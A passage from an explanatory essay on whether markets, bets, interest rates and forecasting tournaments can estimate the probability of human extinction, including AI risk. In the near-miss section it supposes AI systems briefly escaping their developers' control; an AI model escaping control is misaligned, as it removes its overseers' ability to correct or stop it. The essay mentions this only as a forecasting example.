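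The difference matters even more if the machine keeps taking in observations. If people are alive in 2101, someone can add that fact to the list, and the price of extinction will go to zero. If everyone dies in 2060, no one will add anything, unless automatic sensors keep working and can recognise what has happened. If the machine kept running with no new entries about the world, extinction would still be undecided on its list, so the price would approach a value between $0 and $1 even though humans were extinct. The limit price is therefore certain to match the truth only if the list would eventually record whichever outcome occurs.

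### Prices that change the outcome

A published price can also affect whether people survive. In an extreme version of this, the price alone determines whether a sentence is true, as with the paradoxical sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues consider an endless series of such sentences, one for each day, and prove that a logical inductor's price for each day's sentence on that day approaches 50 cents as the days go on. The price gets so close that no efficient trader can reliably predict which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

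"Logical Induction" compares this to a person whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks her how likely it is that, at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow, she will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If she becomes confident that the claim is true, her probability rises above 80%, which makes it false. If she becomes confident that it is false, her probability falls below 80%, which makes it true. As 10 a.m. approaches, her probability should end up so close to 80% that she can't be sure what the scanner will show.

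Suppose a government will look at the price of extinction on 1 January and take drastic action if it is 50 cents or more. Suppose also that the action is certain to save humanity, and that everyone will die without it. A price of 10 cents leads to extinction and a price of 90 cents leads to survival, so both are badly wrong. A price close to 50 cents looks less wrong, but then a tiny difference in price decides whether humanity survives. The theorem doesn't guarantee a price near 50 cents, because it concerns an endless series of days and the government looks at the price only once.

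The frozen limit price does not help this government. Once the inductor has set the price for 1 January, anyone who knows the government's rule can work out the outcome. If the list includes that rule and its effects, the inductor's later prices will go to $0 or $1. The limit will be correct, but it depends on a price the government has already used.

Real governments would probably respond more gradually. Suppose the risk of extinction is 30% if the published price is zero, and each extra cent in the price prompts enough effort to lower the risk by two percentage points. A published price of 5 cents then leads to a risk of 20%, and a price of 12 cents leads to a risk of 6%. Only a price of 10 cents matches the risk it leads to, which is 10%.

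If a high price makes things worse, more than one price may match the risk that results from publishing it. Suppose that developers work cautiously while the price is below 20 cents, and the risk is then 5%. A higher price alarms rival countries, which rush to build military AI, and the risk rises to 40%. A published price of 5 cents would be accurate, and so would a price of 40 cents. Even people who agreed about all the evidence and its implications would have no reason to call either price the better forecast, though they would have an excellent reason to publish 5 cents, since that would keep the risk lower.

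One way around this is to ask for a separate price for each policy, using the conditional prices that logical inductors allow. In the example with the rival countries, the price of a contract on extinction would be 5 cents if developers work cautiously and 40 cents if the countries race. If publishing these prices affects the risk only through the choice between caution and racing, both stay accurate whatever people decide.

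## Pricing an event after which nobody can be paid

In a logical inductor, a share that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worth $1 in every world where that happens. But human traders could not spend the dollar in those worlds, so the share's price in their market falls to zero, no matter how likely they think extinction is.

### The break-even price

Let E be any event and let X be human extinction before the market settles. A share in E costs p dollars and pays $1 if E happens. We can ignore interest and assume that a buyer would otherwise keep her p dollars in savings until settlement. If X happens, her savings and her winnings are equally worthless, so only the worlds without X affect her choice. In those worlds she gives up p dollars and gets $1 whenever E happens, so she breaks even at

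p = P(E | not X),

the probability of E given that humanity survives. If E is extinction itself, this is zero, because humanity can't both survive and die out. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 90% would pay no more for the share than someone who gives it 1%. Both would happily sell it for a cent, since they would keep the cent in every world where a cent is worth having.

A bet on a die roll shows the same effect. A share pays $1 if the die lands on 4, 5 or 6, but the organisers cancel all bets and refund the price, p, if it lands on 1. Three of the six rolls pay $1, two pay nothing and one returns p. The buyer breaks even when p = 3/6 + p/6, which gives p = 0.6. The probability of a 4, 5 or 6 is still 50%, but the share costs 60 cents because the cancellation removes one of the three losing rolls. A share that paid on a 1 would be worthless, since its only winning roll is the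 one that cancels the bet.

Nobody gives refunds after extinction, but the buyer couldn't spend one anyway. However, if she would otherwise have spent the money before the end instead of saving it, she will pay less for the share. If a roll of 1 kills everyone, she will pay only 50 cents. For the same reason, she will pay only 83 cents for a safe bond that returns $1 after the roll, and 50 is 60% of 83. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) state the general rule that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors believe about the worlds where money still has value.

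An ideal market would have the same problem. Its traders have unlimited money, information and time, but they still couldn't spend their winnings after extinction. Anyone who defines the correct estimate of the probability of extinction as an ideal market's price must therefore also assume that the traders value a dollar as much in a world without survivors as in any other. No real trader values money in anything like this way, so evidence about how well real markets work gives little support to the claim that this ideal market's prices would be accurate.

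### Events linked to extinction

The distortion also affects shares that people could trade and collect on. By Bayes' rule, the break-even price equals

p = P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X)).

The table assumes a 10% probability of extinction before settlement.

| Event | Probability | Risk of extinction if it happens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty that makes AI safer | 20% | 2% | 21.8 cents |
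| A coin landing heads | 50% | 10% | 50 cents |
| A war between nuclear powers | 5% | 40% | 3.3 cents |

Shares in events that make survival more likely cost too much, and shares in events that make it less likely cost too little. If extinction before settlement has a probability of 1%, a share can be overpriced by at most about 1% of its event's true probability. Underpricing can be much larger. If a plague has a 1% probability of occurring and would then have a 90% probability of killing everyone, a share that pays $1 if it occurs costs only a tenth of a cent instead of one cent.

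The prospect of extinction distorts a contract's price only if extinction could come before the contract settles. If a president might order today that missiles launch in three weeks, a contract on the order can settle tomorrow and the winners will have time to spend their money, so its price is roughly right even if the launch would kill everyone.

Traders can also disagree about a price when they agree on the event's probability. Say Ann and Ben both give the treaty a 20% probability. Ann thinks extinction is very unlikely either way, so she values a share at about 20 cents. Ben puts the risk of extinction at 60% overall and at 10% with the treaty, so he values the share at 0.2 × 0.9/0.4, or 45 cents. If he buys it from her for 30 cents, both expect to gain. This gives pessimists a bet that pays if they survive to use the money. But an observer can't tell from a rising price whether traders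 have become more hopeful about the treaty or more worried about what will happen without it.

### Risk-neutral probability

Economists call the price of a share, after allowing for interest, the risk-neutral probability of its event. To calculate it for a trader, we multiply her probability for each outcome by the value of a dollar to her in that outcome, and rescale the results to sum to 1. If a house has a 1% probability of burning down and a dollar would be worth three times as much to its owner afterwards, the risk-neutral probability of a fire is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.99), or 2.9%. The owner is therefore willing to pay more for insurance than her expected loss.

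A nuclear war might leave traders alive but make dollars nearly worthless. If the war has a 5% probability and a dollar would keep a tenth of its value, the risk-neutral probability is about 0.5%. A contract that pays out if the war happens would cost more in the currency of a country far from the fighting than in dollars, because the payout would keep more of its value.

For extinction, the multiplier is zero, so the risk-neutral probability is zero too. Zero is the right number for a trader who wants as much spendable money as possible, but unlike her answer to the genie's wheel, it doesn't measure how likely she thinks extinction is.

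### Who loses money while humanity survives

The researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks the lack of payment is a secondary difficulty. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, he points out that some catastrophes would leave survivors and others, such as a nuclear winter, would take time to kill everyone, so markets might keep working for a while. He worries more that people are irrational about such risks and that markets do little to correct them. Someone who greatly overestimates the risk and bets accordingly gradually loses all her money, but someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the disaster happens.

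Suppose somebody could guarantee payment even after extinction. Ann puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year and Ben puts it at 2%. They start with equal wealth and bet against each other every year using the Kelly criterion. After 50 years of survival, Ben's share of the money has fallen from 50% to 28%, and the market price has fallen from about 1.05% to 0.63%. This can happen even if Ben is right, because humanity has a 36% chance of surviving 50 years at a yearly risk of 2%. Anyone alive to look up the market's history would then find that Ben had lost every bet.

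Not all of this is bias. A Kelly bettor's share of the wealth follows Bayes' rule, so an observer who began with equal confidence in Ann and Ben would also give Ben's view 28%. Fifty years of survival are 2.6 times as probable if Ann is right as if Ben is, so they are evidence for her view. But the evidence is weak, and people are likely to overrate it because 50 correct predictions out of 50 look far more impressive than a likelihood ratio of 2.6 justifies.

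Removing the guarantee biases the price. Ben then has no reason to buy shares in extinction, so the price falls to zero in the first year, before survival has provided any evidence.

### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers doubt that survival is evidence even to this extent, because nobody could observe the alternative. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives an example with a supervolcano. Suppose that an enormous eruption has a 50% probability in a million years of human evolution, and that humans would have a 10% chance of surviving it. Humans are here today if either no eruption occurred (50%) or one did and they survived it (5%). Given that they survived, the probability that an eruption occurred is 5/55, or about 9%. If survivors take that 9% as the probability of an eruption, their estimate will be 5.5 times too low.

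The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. No survivor's history could include a disaster that nobody can survive, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in the historical record for such events. They apply this to hazards whose frequency people estimate mainly from traces on Earth, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby supernovae. Craters on the Moon would avoid the problem in principle, because impacts there don't affect whether anyone survives on Earth. But scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period about four billion years ago.

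The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that some histories are unobservable, but argues that this doesn't distort estimates from the record in the way that survivorship bias would. A calculation shows where Thomas and those who claim there is a bias can disagree. Suppose we want to know whether the probability of an eruption is 50% or 5%, and our record contains no eruptions.

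| | If eruptions have a 50% probability | If eruptions have a 5% probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | 55% | 95.5% | 1.74 |
| No eruption, given that humans survive | 91% | 99.5% | 1.09 |
| Humans survive and no eruption occurs | 50% | 95% | 1.90 |

If we take our survival for granted, the record without eruptions is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.09. If we also count our survival as evidence, the ratio is 1.90. This is exactly the ratio we would get from safely watching a distant planet go through a period without eruptions, so the anthropic shadow disappears.

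There is a good reason to count survival as evidence about risk. If a patient wakes up after surgery without knowing whether she had an operation that kills 1% of patients or one that kills 60%, waking up should make her more confident that she had the safer one. She could never have observed her own death, but she was about 2.5 times as likely to wake up after the safer operation.

The shadow returns if a person reasons as if she were randomly drawn from all existing observers, as in the Doomsday argument. With a large number of planets, some observers will survive whether eruptions are common or rare, so the only evidence left is the fraction of observers who find a clean record. This gives the ratio of 1.09 again. The dispute therefore depends partly on the choice of reference class.

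Some evidence avoids the dispute. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, uses when the Earth formed. If cosmic catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before many catastrophes had time to happen. The Earth's age therefore puts an upper bound on how frequent such catastrophes are. This works only for dangers that have threatened planets throughout the history of the universe, so like humanity's survival record, it can't put an upper bound on the risk from AI.

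### Paying the pessimist first

The simplest way to bet on extinction is to reverse the order of payment. The optimist pays now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity is still alive at an agreed date. The economist Garett Jones described such a contract on Econlib (2012) as an "uninsurance" policy, because the person who writes it collects the premium upfront and pays out only if humanity survives.

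Suppose Ben receives $1 today and will repay R dollars if humanity survives. Let r be the return he would want over the whole period for waiting, leaving the risk of extinction aside. If he were certain to repay, the debt would cost him R/(1 + r) in today's terms. He thinks there is a probability p that he will never repay because everyone will be dead. He breaks even when 1 = (1 − p)R/(1 + r), so

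p = 1 − (1 + r)/R.

If Ben accepts the contract only for the money, and has no cheaper way to borrow, he must think extinction at least this likely.

The best-known example is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless uncontrolled AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are living on the Earth's surface. R is therefore 2 over about 13 years, and the implied probability depends heavily on the interest rate.

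| Yearly real interest rate | 1 + r over 13 years | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2% | 1.29 | 35% |
| 4% | 1.67 | 17% |
| 5.5% | 2.01 | 0% |

At 5.5%, the bet is an ordinary loan. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below this level. His side of the bet is almost no evidence of his view of AI. If he would otherwise have invested the $100, extinction would have wiped out that investment too, so he gains from the bet whenever it pays more than the investment would, even if he expects the world to end.

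The formula's 35% is also a poor guide to what Yudkowsky believed in 2017. He wrote in the comments that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong belief. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he could exploit this by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the first bet's end date in 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years is a real return of at least about 19% a year. At an interest rate of 2%, the bet implies a probability of about 46% that the world ends before that date, although the period is less than a third as long as in the first bet.

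These contracts have a trust problem. Ben benefits only if he spends the money before extinction. If he sets aside $2 to be sure he can repay, he ties up $2 to receive $1. If he spends everything, he may be unable to repay the optimist. A strong belief in extinction increases this risk, because people who expect no future have little reason to save.

The optimist will want a higher repayment to cover this risk. Econlib suggests that $2 in 12 years should be plenty for each dollar today if the pessimist offers collateral, and perhaps $4 if he doesn't. At an interest rate of 5%, the formula gives a probability of 10% for $2 and 55% for $4, but most of the 55% reflects the optimist's doubt that the pessimist will repay. Collateral can help if the pessimist can keep using it. Someone who borrows against her house, for example, can spend the cash and still live there.

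The chance that a bettor will die also affects the price. A reader of Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future* pointed out in a comment that a personal bet on extinction before 2040 is a bet that either humanity or the bettor will die before then. An old man without heirs might take the money just because he expects to be dead by 2030. Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet partly deals with this by passing the debt and the claim to their heirs.

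Ordinary lenders also compete with the optimist. The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Caplan's announcement, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If a bank offers Ben a loan at 6%, he has no financial reason to accept 19% from an optimist. With enough lenders, R would fall to the normal cost of a loan, even if Ben were certain of doom. A public bet can still have worse terms than a bank loan because the parties also want publicity or the pessimist can't get a loan.

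Caplan argues that people who expect AI to kill everyone should be borrowing enormous sums to enjoy their last years, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years, but it is much weaker against moderate estimates. Suppose someone can borrow for ten years at a real rate of 8% and would want 2% a year to delay spending. By the formula, borrowing to spend more makes sense only if she puts the probability of extinction within those ten years above 1 − 1.22/2.16, or 44%. At 30%, she should not borrow. Even at 60% she might borrow little, because each extra dollar of spending brings less enjoyment than the last, and a large debt could ruin her if humanity survives.

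### Refuge tickets

Another solution is to trade something that people would want *during* a catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposed tickets to a refuge. The refuge might be in a mine, with years of food and power, and would always be occupied. Most occupants would be expert hunter-gatherers or farmers and technicians, but about thirty places would go to amateurs, and a ticket would give its holder one of these places for a certain period. People would trade tickets years in advance, and a ticket would stay valuable until very close to the end.

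The price of a refuge ticket also depends on interest rates, on how rich people are and on the local economy. Hanson therefore suggests, in *Compare Refuge, Resort* on Overcoming Bias, pairing each refuge with a nearby resort that is equally plain but offers little protection, such as a cheap airport hotel with the refuge dug beneath it. The number of resort tickets that people would exchange for one refuge ticket would then indicate the danger, because interest rates and wealth affect both tickets in much the same way.

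Let d be the probability of a disaster during the stay, s the amount by which the refuge raises the holder's chance of surviving it, L the amount that survival is worth to her in dollars and v the value of an ordinary stay. A refuge ticket is worth v + d × s × L to her and a resort ticket is worth v, so the exchange ratio is

1 + d × s × L / v.

With d at 1 in 10,000, s at 50%, L at $5 million and v at $500, the ratio is 1.5. It would also be 1.5 if the disaster were half as likely and survival were worth $10 million to her. We therefore can't infer the probability of the disaster from the ratio alone, because the ratio also depends on the quality of the refuge and the value of life afterwards, which might be grim.

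For human extinction, s causes the most trouble. If a disaster would kill the people in the refuge as well, s is zero and the disaster adds nothing to the price, however likely it is. Refuge tickets therefore measure the risk of disasters that some people would survive. Hanson suggests several levels of refuge, some protecting only against mild disasters and others against extreme ones. Ticket prices at each level could show how quickly the risk falls as severity rises. Forecasters could then extrapolate to disasters that no refuge would withstand, much as scientists extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones. This would help little in estimating the risk from an AI that could find and open every refuge.

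Fox adds that people must be able to reach the refuge in time, and that those in charge must still honour the tickets. Hanson partly answers both objections. Refuges could sell second- and third-priority tickets for each place, to be used if earlier holders fail to arrive, and the combined price of a place's tickets would then depend less on the risk of arriving late. He argues that the risk of tickets not being honoured would mislead policy-makers only if it were higher under one policy than another.

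He is mainly interested in such comparisons. One ticket could be valid only if a government had begun a geo-engineering programme, and another only if it had not. If refuge tickets cost fewer resort tickets with the programme than without it, traders expect less danger with it. Errors in s, L and v that are shared by both ratios matter less in this comparison. The comparison can still mislead if the government would start the programme only after bad news about the climate. Refuge tickets would then cost more with the programme even if it reduced the danger.

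Armstrong's objection applies to refuge tickets too. Someone who never buys a ticket saves a little money each year compared with someone who always does, until the year when she needs one.

### Markets in near misses

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Armstrong suggests betting on events that come close to a catastrophe but leave people alive, an idea he says he had heard before. Examples include large meteors that pass between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and accidents with nuclear or biological technology. These events can repeat, so people who are too optimistic would lose money as regularly as people who are too pessimistic, which should make the prices more accurate.

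The price of a bet on a near miss measures only the probability of the near miss. To estimate the probability of extinction from it, we also need to know how much rarer extinction is than a near miss. For asteroids, we can work out most of this from geometry. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle with that radius has 60², or 3,600, times the area of the Earth's disc. If we ignore the Earth's gravity, about one in 3,600 asteroids that come within the Moon's distance will hit the Earth. If a market gave a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 to a very large asteroid coming that close, the implied yearly probability of a collision would be about 1 in 3.6 million.

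No similar calculation links a laboratory accident, or an AI system that briefly escapes its developers' control, to human extinction. Two traders might agree that there will be ten such escapes in the next decade, while one thinks each has a 1% chance of causing extinction and the other thinks the chance is one in a billion. As with Kelly bettors who agree about every question that settles early, the market would price only what the traders agree on, which is the number of escapes.

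The link between near misses and catastrophes can also change. A frightening accident may lead governments to introduce precautions, so a decade with many near misses could make the next decade safer. If there are few near misses, people may have become more careful, or they may have stopped reporting accidents. The market would still help estimate how often accidents happen, which is one of the inputs needed for estimating the probability of extinction.

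### Real interest rates

If thousands of people traded contracts that paid the pessimist first, the result would closely resemble the huge existing market for loans and bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using that market to forecast advanced AI. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. In both cases they want to lend less and borrow more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

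In a simple version of the standard theory, the yearly real rate is approximately

ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value and δ is the yearly probability of extinction. With ρ at 0.5%, γ at 2 and g at 1%, the rate is 2.5% if there is no risk of extinction. A yearly extinction risk of 1% raises it to 3.5%, but so does an increase in expected growth from 1% to 1.5%. The interest rate therefore can't show which of the two people expect. Greater uncertainty about future consumption pushes the other way, because people save more as a precaution.

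In their original post, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They suggested that either investors are right that transformative AI is unlikely within that time, or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will arrive.

Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over a century amounts to a risk of about 0.18% a year. Even if every investor accepted it, and every such catastrophe made money worthless, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the interest rate, a change that other influences could easily hide. A 50% probability of extinction by 2050 would be harder to hide, since it amounts to almost 3% a year. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that few investors act on estimates that high, but they hardly distinguish Ord's view from the view that there is no risk.

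The evidence for the theory concerns growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a 2026 version of the paper finds that countries with higher expected and actual growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship. But comparing countries can't test the extinction part of the theory, because extinction would affect every country.

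Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if faster progress made investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases when the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier.

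The result is fairly strong for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. For 30 days on either side, the overall fall is no longer statistically significant once the test corrects for the number of bonds examined, but the fall around the 17 releases is still significant by one of the two main methods.

In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means one that makes money worthless, which could be extinction or a world so rich that nobody needs money. Added up over 30 releases, the second figure comes to 2.9 points a year. Investors would have had to start with a very high estimate for it to fall that far, so this reading is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and consider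 several alternatives:

- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to have less to spend.
- AI may enrich wealthy households, which save more of their money and so drive interest rates down.
- AI may improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. The price of insurance against a US default gives this little support, because it changed little around the releases.

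They also use the rule about price ratios to separate extinction from other causes. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction would not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for long maturities around the releases. Investors must therefore have changed their minds about something in the worlds where money still has value, such as future inflation. They may also have changed their minds about extinction, but that would not have affected the ratio.

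Other critics question the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For instance, if AI leads to new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, a dollar may be worth more in a rich future than it is today, which gives people a reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi mention models with a growing variety of goods in which yields stay flat or fall when people expect faster growth. Low rates would then be poor evidence against the arrival of transformative AI, whether it turns out well or badly.

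Personal saving is also hard to interpret. Fox points out that most people who don't save for retirement are just bad at planning ahead, and that someone who expects an extreme future may save more, in case money from before still has value.

Investors who expect extinction also have little power to correct the interest rate. Suppose one of them thinks a 30-year bond should yield 4% instead of 2%, and bets that its price will fall. If other investors soon agree, the bond will lose about 44% of its value and she will make a large profit. If they never agree and humanity dies out in 20 years, she will have earned nothing by being right. She therefore has to predict when other people will become afraid, and she has no reason to trade on a well-founded fear if she expects nobody else to share it.

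## Judging extinction estimates before any outcome is known

An investor who fears extinction makes money only if other investors come to share her fear. Some forecasting researchers deliberately pay people in a similar way, by how well they predict other forecasters' answers, because ordinary forecasting contests work poorly for extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for the distant outcome. Any substitute for scoring forecasts against the outcome may measure how well forecasters agree instead of how accurate they are.

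### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest experiment of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were specialists in the dangers under discussion. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

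Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how it worked. Participants first gave their own forecasts. Superforecasters and experts then debated in separate groups and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another debate. Finally, the merged groups saw one another's forecasts and arguments and could revise again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

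The organisers couldn't reward anyone for being right about extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for things like persuading other participants, forecasting smaller disasters such as a limited nuclear exchange, and guessing what other people would say.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. The two groups also disagreed much more about extinction than about lesser disasters. The median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 10.25% among experts and 4% among superforecasters. But Clancy calculates that the yearly risk of extinction from such pathogens implied by the experts' forecasts is 143 times the risk implied by the superforecasters'.

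If the two sides had disagreed mainly because each lacked information the other had, months of discussion should have brought them closer. They didn't converge, which suggests that they started from different priors or weighed the same arguments differently. Agreement wouldn't have shown that they were right, though, since people can also converge because they are tired of arguing.

### Who predicted the others best

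Participants also had to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Clancy reports how participants' own estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, varied with how well they predicted the two groups' answers.

| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

Clancy takes this as a reason to trust the lower estimates, because people who can predict what their opponents will say probably understand their opponents' arguments best. The best predictors in the two groups also gave fairly similar estimates, which differed by less than a factor of three.

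But someone can know what other people believe without knowing whether it is true, as when a pollster accurately predicts how many people believe in astrology. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose estimate is far above everyone else's will often predict the others badly, even if her estimate is right. Carelessness could also lead people both to predict others badly and to give high estimates. Most estimates of extinction are close to zero, so a number picked without much thought is more likely to be too high than too low.

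Clancy's other evidence is a better sign of bias. The tournament asked how likely it was that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI gave 0.14%, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has no obvious effect on asteroids or volcanoes, so general optimism or pessimism probably influenced some of these answers. The difference doesn't show which group was biased. Clancy suspects the pessimists were, because gloomy people may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe, while superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail. He thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right.

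### The first questions to settle

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. In its post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

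Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Each of the four results was between two and four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, therefore overstates the evidence that the experts understood AI better. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, which made them less accurate there. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram,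 the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This weakens the argument Clancy made a year earlier. If people with low estimates predicted others' estimates well because they had better judgement about the future, they should have done better on these questions too. However, the test is not very sensitive, because 38 questions are too few to reliably rank people of similar skill.

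### Reciprocal scoring

The tournament's questions about other people's forecasts used a method called reciprocal scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that work separately. Each person's prize depends on how close her answer is to the other team's median, which she can't see. If she expects the other team to be competent and hard-working, her best guess about its median is also her best guess about the truth.

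She therefore does best to be honest only if she thinks the other team is unbiased, works hard and has the same information as she does, and if she has no friend on that team with whom she can agree on a number. Karger and colleagues give an example in which three forecasters have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero with no effort, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or arrive at 500 million through serious modelling. Each wins a prize only if all three give the same answer. If the other two say zero, the third does best to say zero as well, so the method can reward all of them for a lazy and absurd answer. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if the forecasters know that one of them always does the modelling, and if they all expect careful work to lead to the same number.

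Hard work doesn't remove the problem if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose both teams rely on a model that gives a 1% probability of extinction, and one forecaster finds an error in it. The corrected model gives 10%. Her penalty is the squared distance between her answer and the other team's median, so if she is sure that nobody on that team will find the error, she minimizes her penalty by answering 1%.

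Karger and colleagues reply that a large team will probably find whatever she has found. If each of its 50 members has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But the method works less well for rarer insights. If each member has only a 1% chance of finding an error, the probability that all of them miss it is 60.5%. Assuming that one discovery convinces a whole team, she should announce 0.605 × 1% + 0.395 × 10%, or about 4.6%, although she believes 10%.

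Karger and colleagues also ran an experiment on questions with real outcomes. In June 2021, 1,284 people online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One competed for prizes based on the outcomes, another competed for prizes based on closeness to the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

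On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 with prizes for matching the outcomes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the lottery group. Prizes for matching the outcomes did slightly better on a second measure, which used each participant's whole range of estimates.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but it doesn't show that the method would work for extinction. The superforecasters in the study were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so the other participants were trying to match people who had a financial reason to be right. If two teams predict each other's extinction estimates, neither team has that reason.

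### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that uses its last forecast in place of an outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all earlier forecasts and announces a probability. After each announcement, the market closes with a small, fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.

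The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else gets paid for moving the forecast towards the final one. If the previous forecast was m, hers is q and the final one is r, her payment is

r ln(q/m) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m)).

Suppose she raises the forecast from 10% to 20%. She gains 0.085 if the final forecast is 25% and loses 0.077 if it is 5%. Her expected payment is highest if she announces her expected value for the final forecast.

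An earlier forecaster can benefit from honesty because the final forecaster will know her forecast and much more. A rational person expects new evidence to leave her probability unchanged on average. If her probability is 20%, she therefore expects the final forecast to average 20% too, as long as later forecasters believe her and respond rationally.

A forecaster who is scored against later forecasters can be tempted to mislead them. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a forecaster's information leads her to 49%, but different information could have led her to 99%, and the only person who forecasts after her knows almost nothing. Her score depends on how well her forecast matches her successor's, and a confident match scores higher than an unsure one. If she tells the truth, both say about 49% and she scores −0.69. If she claims 99%, her successor believes her and she scores −0.055.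 Lying no longer improves her score once enough well-informed people forecast after her, because their information outweighs her false claim.

The proof also assumes that all the forecasters share a prior and that their information is independent, given the outcome. Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction, where people start from different priors and many have read the same few arguments. Suppose most forecasters accept a theory that keeps the forecast at 3%. Someone with excellent reasons to reject the theory raises the forecast to 30%, but later forecasters ignore her and the final forecast is 3%. By the formula, she loses about 0.25, and no outcome will ever prove her right. She would have lost nothing by repeating the 3%.

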